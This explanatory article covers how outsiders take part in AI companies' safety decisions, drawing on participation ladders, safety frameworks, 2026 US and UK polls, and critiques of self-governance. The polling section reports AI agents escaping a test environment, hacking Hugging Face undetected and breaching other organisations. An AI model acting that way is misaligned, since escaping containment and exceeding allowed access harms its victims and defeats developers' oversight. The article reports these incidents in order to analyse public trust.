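# Public scepticism toward AI companies' safety programmes, and how outsiders take part in AI safety decisions

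## What AI companies decide about safety, and what it means to take part

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and releases them for others to use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are among the largest. Much of AI safety consists of choices that developers make about their own products, such as what a model should refuse to do, how much risk is acceptable, and when a model is ready for release. Some laws now affect these choices, but developers still mostly make them on their own, and most of the people a mistake would harm have no say in them. Critics object to this. Companies and governments have tried to involve outsiders, but in such different ways that "public participation" can mean almost anything from receiving a leaflet to casting a vote.

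### Four kinds of decision

Arguments about who should decide on AI safety often go wrong because people have different decisions in mind. Asking users whether a chatbot should share political opinions is very different from asking them whether the company should train a more powerful model next year.

The decision that users notice most is how a model should behave. Developers set this out in model rules, the written principles they train a model to follow. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution. Company staff write these documents, though both companies have sometimes asked members of the public for their views.

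Risk tolerance is the greatest risk, in probability and severity of harm, that the decision-maker will accept. It differs from a risk threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which the developer's policy requires added safeguards or a halt. In a rough parallel with roads, the number of deaths a year that a government will accept is a tolerance, and the speed limit is a threshold.

Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when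 it could do all the engineering work without human intervention if connected to laboratory equipment. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel ones.

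The tolerances behind these thresholds are much harder to find. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but on probability it says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry is a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Neither phrase contains a number, so whoever judges what counts as sufficient or significant in each case in effect sets the tolerance.

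At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to the framework. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) used to set the thresholds.

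When a company decides whether to release a model, it has to apply its safety framework to a specific product with a launch date. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development. The board and the Trust normally receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway.

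Anthropic also commits to an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the model is both capable enough, roughly speaking, to automate AI research and the subject of a public report that leaves out information a safety researcher would need. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls the capability condition a very high bar in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so the record of a single release is usually its system card, which the developer publishes at launch to describe the model's tests and safeguards.

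Decisions about the pace of development are the least documented. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level affects pace, as does Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, provided that it has clear evidence of being well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too, but it declines to promise this regardless of how they behave. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the notes to an April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which leaves the decision with the company without constraining it. Much of the rest depends on budgets and orders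 for computing hardware, which go through executives and boards like any other business decision.

### Who the outsiders are

"Outsider" is also a loose term. The general public has a stake in the worst cases, such as an epidemic, which could harm people who have never used a chatbot. Users are a much narrower group. They see how a model behaves from day to day and can switch to a competitor, but they are self-selected and don't include people harmed by a model they don't use. Other outsiders belong to communities exposed to a particular harm, such as patients at a hospital that relies on a model's advice, or speakers of a language in which a model's safeguards work badly. A national sample may contain only a few such people, or none. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a collective "right to AI" and hold that affected communities know things about their own circumstances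 that designers do not.

Employees know the most about an AI company's work, but most of them have no part in its safety decisions. Anthropic has committed to showing unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to accepting anonymous reports of breaches of the policy. Independent experts take part by invitation, either testing a model or checking the reasoning about it.

Unlike all of these, elected governments have a mandate from voters and can compel a company to act. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments, possibly through national regulation. A government's decisions may still not reflect what its citizens think about AI. In *Lost in Translation*, a study of three national consultations, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) observe that officials tend to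 rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in how the state regulates it.

### Why experts cannot stand in for the public

The outside input that developers describe in their safety frameworks comes mostly from experts. OpenAI lists academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners as sources of feedback on which risks to track. Anthropic wants external reviewers who have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, reasons to be candid, no financial stake in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. These qualifications make people well suited to checking an argument, but don't give them a special right to decide how much danger others should live with.

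A Risk Report contains both sorts of question. It covers what a model can do and how well the safeguards hold, and on these matters a virologist's judgement is worth more than a passer-by's. But the report also has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Even if everyone agreed on the chance that a model would contribute to an epidemic and on how many years it would save in vaccine research, they could still disagree on whether to accept that risk for that benefit. On that question, the virologist's preference would count no more than anyone else's.

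Experts can also misjudge what people need. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions.

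Asking people what they want is not enough if they do not know the options. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers put playgrounds for small children at the top of their list. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and she suspects that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. Somebody who has never heard of a biological threshold is in much the same position when a pollster asks about one. Mushkani and colleagues, who want far more public power over AI, accept that the need for technical oversight may limit participation in high-stakes fields. A public body that decides such questions will therefore need evidence from experts, but this does not mean that the experts should also make the decision. Inviting twenty biosecurity specialists does not show that a developer has heard from the public.

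### The ladder and the spectrum

Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, and she had come to distrust the term. Her article ranks what officials meant by it on an eight-rung ladder, by how much power citizens have over the result. She does not count the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because their purpose is to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer real power to citizens. Without that transfer, in her view, participation is an "empty ritual" that lets officials claim to have considered all sides.

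The Denver case doesn't quite fit this. Arnstein classes it as consultation, a rung she calls a sham when officials offer nothing else, yet the residents changed the programme. How much formal power people have is related to how much effect they have, but the two don't always match.

The participation spectrum is a milder scale derived from the ladder. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run participation exercises, launched it in 1998. It has five levels, and IAP2's (2018) chart gives a goal and a promise to the public for each. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of Engagement*, a guide for government staff, specifies who keeps the power to decide.

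| Level | Promise to the public | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | The organisation |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision | The organisation |
| Involve | To make sure that people's concerns show directly in the options, and report how the input influenced the decision | The organisation |
| Collaborate | To seek advice on solutions and follow it as far as possible | The organisation |
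| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | The public, or a group in which the organisation is one member |

Arnstein thought the lower rungs inferior, but IAP2 does not rank its levels by merit. *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum*, guidance from the association's Australasian branch, describes differing levels as legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and resources available and the degree of public concern. That seems right for small matters such as a software patch, which does not need a vote. But the organisation usually picks the level itself, and the chart does not account for bad faith. The Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the model shows participation only at its most constructive and leaves out what happens when an organisation breaks its promise.

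People disagree about whether even Inform, the bottom level of the IAP2 Spectrum, counts as participation. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tells its staff that informing people gives them no opportunity to participate. IAP2 has been working on a revision that would reflect this point, and it surveyed practitioners on its proposals until June (IAP2, 2026). *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (JPW Communications, 2026), a consultancy's account by someone who took part in the discussions, reports that the final recommendations of late July would make Inform an activity that supports every level and would rename the other four levels. IAP2 had not yet approved the recommendations when she wrote the account.

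Participation-washing, the bad faith that the chart omits, means using public involvement to make a decision look legitimate without giving participants influence over it. Arnstein gives an early example for her bottom rung, in which officials asked a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a new service centre. Its members proudly told others that they had taken part, but after the opening they found that the centre only referred residents to the same old queues across town. An organisation that makes a modest promise and keeps it is not participation-washing. A developer that runs a survey, reports the answers and explains why it changed only one rule has consulted the people it surveyed. If it announces that the public has had its say but never reports what it did with the answers, it has not met even the standard for Consult.

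### One release at five levels

Suppose a developer has trained a model that gives detailed help with laboratory biology. Researchers who have tried it are eager to use it, but tests suggest it would also give a determined amateur real help with a known pathogen. The company could release it with filters that block the dangerous answers and many harmless ones, restrict it to vetted laboratories, or hold it back.

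At the Inform level, the company publishes its test results and reasoning in language non-specialists can follow, and announces what it will do. Outsiders cannot change the plan. The Fish and Wildlife Service says that informing is not a public relations campaign, so the company would have to include the results that count against release.

To consult the public, the company would publish the three options before choosing one, invite comments for some weeks, and then publish what it heard and how that affected its decision. If it asked only biosecurity specialists, it would have consulted experts but left the public at the Inform level.

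Involving people means bringing them in earlier and more than once. A panel might meet when the company chooses which harms to test for, when the results arrive, and when there are draft options to discuss. A nurse on the panel might point out that the filters would block questions about outbreaks in places with no specialist to ask. The company would still make the choice, but it would have to reflect that concern in the options themselves, for instance by including a separate tier of access for health workers.

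Under Collaborate, the panel would help design the process and the options, and would work with the company to find a preferred solution. It might suggest something nobody at the company had proposed, such as a trial release to public health agencies with a fixed review date. The company promises to follow the panel's advice "as far as possible" and decides what that means.

At the Empower level, the company commits in advance to do what the panel decides, even if the panel decides against a release. A federal agency can seldom offer this because the law generally forbids it to give its authority away, but a private company has more freedom to do so. Giving the panel the evidence it needs is harder. A developer has good reason to keep the most important test results secret, since they describe what an attacker could achieve, and Anthropic reserves the right to redact such material from its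 public reports. The panel would have to either see this material under a duty of confidence or decide without some of the evidence.

### Three questions to ask of any mechanism

The level of participation an organisation claims for an exercise is a poor guide to what took place. Three simpler questions are more useful, and the first is who chose the question put to participants. Arnstein quotes an account of a meeting in New Haven where 300 residents wanted to know why they had not helped write a grant proposal. The officials running the meeting instead called for a show of hands on each item in the proposal, beginning with a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. A developer can do the same by asking how strict the filters on its biology model should be when many people would rather discuss whether to release it.

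One of IAP2's core values, as reproduced in the State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation*, is that participants learn how their input affected the decision. This requires a published record of what people said and what changed, and ideally some sign that the change would not have happened anyway.

Who has the final say depends on the decision as much as on the forum. A panel could have the final say over the biology model's filter settings but not over its release, and a company could truthfully describe that as empowerment.

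## What opinion polls show about trust in AI companies

Opinion polls show that most people in the United States are not content to leave safety decisions to AI companies, though it is harder to tell what they would prefer. Answering a poll does not give people a say in what the companies do.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Three large American polls appeared in the autumn of 2026, after months of news about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July OpenAI acknowledged that some of its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

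Other developers also had incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, Pointer (2026) lists private companies, research institutions and several government agencies among the victims of AI agents from major technology firms.

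In September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). By 20 September, 69% of Americans polled by Reuters and Ipsos said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

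### Three American polls

That Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Of the respondents, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing. Another 13% thought a slowdown would be a bad thing, and roughly a third were unsure or did not answer. Reuters's report paraphrases these questions, so readers can't tell whether people picked "not far enough" from a set of answers or agreed with a statement.

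Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had "not so much", which add up to the 74% in the headlines. Only 3% had a lot of trust. Respondents supported requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", by 86% to 9%. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and published the results on 30 September. The interviews ended before President Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with AI executives on 29 September, so the answers don't reflect reactions to it.

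Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about pace. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the poll, has the share for each:

- stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated: 30%
- slow development down for the same purpose: 47%
- continue at the current pace: 14%
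- speed up: 5%

The first two add up to the "nearly eight in 10" in news reports, but most of those people would let development go on. Even after that summer, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The pace was about right for 27%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) were worried about its speed, and people under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

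Few respondents had much faith in politicians either. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

### Opinion before the summer

Americans distrusted AI companies long before the Hugging Face attack, so these numbers are not simply a reaction to it. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a survey of 1,001 Americans commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In that survey, 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves and 72% wanted to slow AI down.

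Views on the pace of AI don't seem to have changed much during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in February, almost the same share as the Associated Press and NORC found in September. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the September poll picked one of the three answers. Without the undecided, Pew's figure would be 75%, so if anything the February sample was more worried. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May.

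Quinnipiac's polls show a real rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good, but nearly all of it came before the agent incidents. The share was 44% in April 2025, according to Barron (2025) in *Quinnipiac Poll*. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that it had reached 55% by March 2026, and in September it was 53%. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size.

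The longest series goes back to 2021, when Pew first asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, calculates that the concerned then outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of more than five to one. Pew changed the question slightly between the two polls. The 2021 version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. This change seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

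Trust in companies has changed less steadily. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup polled in May and asked about all businesses that use AI, such as banks and supermarket chains, not just AI developers. So none of these series can show whether trust in the developers fell after July.

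### Britain

In Britain, too, three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies around the beginning of October, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov also found, in *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

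A comparison of this kind would help with the American figures too. Some of the 74% who distrust the leaders of AI companies may simply dislike big business, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people distrust the leaders of banks or oil companies. Polls from two rich English-speaking countries are also a poor guide to opinion in places like India or Brazil.

### Distrust, regulation and wanting a say

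Distrust of AI companies, support for government rules and a wish to be consulted are separate attitudes, though people who cite these polls often treat them as one. Someone might distrust OpenAI but expect a government agency to do worse. Someone else might trust the company and still want it to follow rules, as most people do with airlines.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
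|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none | Distrust of companies |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not | Distrust of companies' safety work |
| Quinnipiac | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards | 86% support | Support for rules, whoever writes them |
| Quinnipiac | What companies should do about pace | 77% slow down or stop | Views on pace |
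| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing | Views on pace |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | Views on pace |
| AP-NORC | Which party would handle AI better | 39% trust neither | Trust in politicians |

The poll questions about the pace of AI development don't measure any of the three. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a law, a promise from the companies, or no particular response.

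Many Americans distrust the government on AI as well as the companies. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, so presumably many Americans want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to do so badly.

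People also disagree on who should write the rules. In another survey by Gallup, 54% said the government should and 53% said companies should agree on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company write its own, which is roughly how safety frameworks work now. A much larger majority, 72%, wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) likewise found that voters favoured caution but disagreed over who should be in charge.

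None of the questions above measures the third attitude. The closest comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that works on risks from AI, which asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents' top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. This result counts against the idea that people distrust the companies because they want to decide for themselves, though people who choose a regulator may still want it to consult the public. To measure that wish directly, a pollster would have to ask something like whether a company should consult people such as the respondent before releasing a powerful model, or whether the respondent would spend a weekend on a panel about it.

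Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, expects self-driving lorries to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He evidently feels that he has no influence, but his remark doesn't show that he would want to join a panel or expect it to make a difference.

### Wording, agreement bias and knowledge

Small changes in wording can turn a minority view into a majority one. In mid-September CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, and very few thought AI should stop completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). About a week later, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "stop". These results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option applied only to powerful systems, and only until their safety could be evaluated. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful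 AI systems has broad support* (2025) had found 67% support for a pause. Its question attributed the idea to "some experts" and asked only whether people supported or opposed it. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow down, and more chose that than "stop".

Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. In March, when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% good. In May, Gallup also offered "equal amounts of harm and good", and 52% chose it, while 39% chose harm and 9% good. Roser compared five American surveys that recruit respondents at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. He left out polls of people who sign themselves up, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

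Answers also depend on whether a question is about society or the respondent. In October, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each, with hardly any difference between the parties. That may be a genuine consensus, but agreement bias would produce much the same pattern, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, especially if they have never thought about it. Pollsters could test for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for instance that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human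 AI before they can show how to control it.

Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness when they mention no drawbacks, because it is then hard to think of a reason to answer no. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 76% answered yes when asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

The best evidence comes from questions that force a choice. Agreement bias can't explain the answers to these questions, because nobody can agree with both sides. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Still, "slower"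 is a vague description of what people would give up, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned a two-year wait for a cancer drug.

Many respondents know little about AI. In April 2025, 17% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they knew hardly anything about it and 34% that they knew just some. By May 2026, 70% described themselves to Gallup as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, but neither pollster tested respondents' knowledge. A lack of knowledge hardly matters for some questions, since people can decide whether they trust a chief executive without understanding machine learning, but it matters much more for technical details such as risk thresholds. The 86% support for independent safety standards does not help an official decide what those standards should be.

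The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs people on AI before asking for their views. It tells them, for example, that some AI programs have violated regulations without being instructed to, and that some have unintentionally treated certain groups in a biased way. Respondents who have read this are better prepared than the average person, but they have learned only what the Program chose to tell them.

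## The argument that safety programmes are set from the top down, and the replies

Polls measure how many people object to AI companies running their own safety programmes, but a majority can be wrong. Critics who call the programmes "top-down" tend to combine four arguments: people should consent to the risks they bear, developers have a conflict of interest, small groups of similar people overlook harms, and a rule gives no assurance if its author can rewrite it alone. Separating them helps because they call for different remedies. An independent regulator could deal with a conflict of interest without consulting the public, but that might not satisfy people who object that they were never consulted.

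### Consent to risk

The consent argument starts from the premise that nobody may expose other people to a serious danger without their agreement. Advanced AI exposes people to such a danger, including people who have never used it, and nobody has asked them. Developers therefore have no right to do what they are doing, even if their judgement of the risk is excellent.

Maas and Moreno Inglés come close to this position in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024). They point out that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. In their view, people would have a real say only if they could refuse to let a system be developed. Wielinga and Buijsman argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) that people affected by AI should have a say even if this does not improve the outcome, because developers can only treat them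 as equals by listening to them.

Consent from every individual is impossible, because one refusal among eight billion people would stop a release. Patients who might have gained a new drug from that release never agreed to go without it, either. In aviation, a government sets aircraft safety standards on behalf of everyone living under a flight path, without asking each householder for permission. The workable version of the argument is therefore weaker. It requires a body that can speak for the people at risk to agree to the level of risk, so someone must first state that level.

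Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. To help estimate the probability, researchers can test how much the model helps a novice and how often its safeguards fail. But for an event that has never happened, their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would put the expected toll at 10 or 1,000 deaths a year.

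No measurement can establish that 100 expected deaths a year is acceptable. That depends on the benefits people get in return, and on whether a small chance of losing a million people at once is worse than losing 100 people every year for certain. The expected toll is the same, but someone could reasonably think the small chance of a million deaths is much worse. If five developers each ran this risk, the expected toll would be 500 a year, so a limit that looks modest for one company does not determine the total risk to the public.

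### Acceptable risk in twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has looked for statements of this kind in the companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

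The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores. The table gives the overall scores and two results on risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
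| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

No company reached 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta did best because it describes, for each kind of risk, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI gives a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but no probability. All twelve companies scored 0% for expressing a tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, as in the sum above.

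A high score in the last column requires a structured process for seeking the public's views on risk tolerance, and conditions under which the company must get regulators' input. Eleven companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which amounts to consulting the public or regulators.

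These scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Scoring also takes judgement. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looks at a wider range of evidence and gives Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives it 21%. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. But a zero is less open to dispute than the difference between 25% and 50%, because readers can check whether a document mentions public consultation.

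xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the researchers rescored the affected criteria. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

The documents support the critics on consent. The companies have not committed to asking the public how much risk is acceptable, and they have not described the risk precisely enough for anyone to agree to it.

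### Conflicts of interest

In *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, written for The Business Times after the 2026 US midterm elections, a former assistant director-general of Unesco argues that somebody without a stake in a model's release should decide whether to release it, or at least check the developer's decision. Developers earn money by releasing models and may fall behind their rivals by holding them back, and people who gain from one answer tend to find reasons for it. She claims that AI is the only industry whose companies may judge the safety of their own products and release them on that basis.

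That is an exaggeration, since makers of many household goods also test their own products. But they generally test against a standard that somebody else wrote, while an AI developer mostly writes its own.

Developers can reply that they have every reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it would probably ruin them. But ruin is the most a company can lose. If an accident that killed ten thousand people would bankrupt it, self-interest gives it no stronger reason to prevent one that would kill ten million, although the public has a much stronger reason to want that one prevented.

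The frameworks let people who have this interest make the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Most of the checks that other dangerous industries use are missing. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and none commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. However, OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, and G42 commits to a yearly external audit of whether it has followed its framework.

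These points are a reason to want an independent check, though they don't prove that any particular release was a mistake. Members of the public could provide that check, but an auditor or a regulator would usually be quicker and know more, so the argument supports outside evaluators more strongly than citizens' assemblies.

### Harms that a small group overlooks

Few people design AI systems, and many of them have similar training and lives. Some harms depend on circumstances they have never experienced, and people who live in those circumstances would notice the harms sooner. In *To democratize or not to democratize AI?*, Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue along these lines that bringing in local knowledge and control makes AI more effective and less harmful.

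This argument rests on better results, and Wielinga and Buijsman point out that any defence of democracy based on its outcomes fails wherever another arrangement has better outcomes. If a developer could find more harms by hiring people from more varied backgrounds, then under this argument it should do that and would owe the public nothing further.

The frameworks do leave out some risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies cover two to four kinds of danger, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and most don't explain why they left others out. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Meta does better after release. It describes workshops for finding new threats and is willing to add new kinds of risk. However, it adds them only once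 a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, and by then it may have missed lesser dangers.

The public might not fill these gaps. A retired teacher, for example, is unlikely to think of a route to a pathogen that virologists missed. She is more likely to notice how a safeguard would affect her neighbours. Safety frameworks are also meant for catastrophes, so if one doesn't mention discrimination, for example, that isn't evidence that the company ignores it. The argument is therefore stronger for rules for how models behave and for the side effects of safeguards than for thresholds on biological weapons. Murphy and Taylor themselves urge care over who takes part and in which decisions.

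### Rules that their author can rewrite

A safety framework is supposed to assure outsiders that a company will act in a certain way even when doing so is against its interests. If the company can change the text whenever that happens, outsiders still have to trust its intentions, which the framework was meant to make unnecessary. Stelling and colleagues make the milder argument that when a company weakens a commitment without explaining why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from the commitment.

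In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. An earlier draft of its safety policy also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind's safety policy used to give a doubling of the pace of AI research, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

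In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote a more important promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause even if no other company paused, and promises a delay only while Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic made the change itself, and no regulator or member of the public had a vote.

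Anthropic has a fair defence here. It published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at other companies. The old pledge was also never absolute, because under one clause Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival developed the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. And a policy that nobody could change would soon be out of date.

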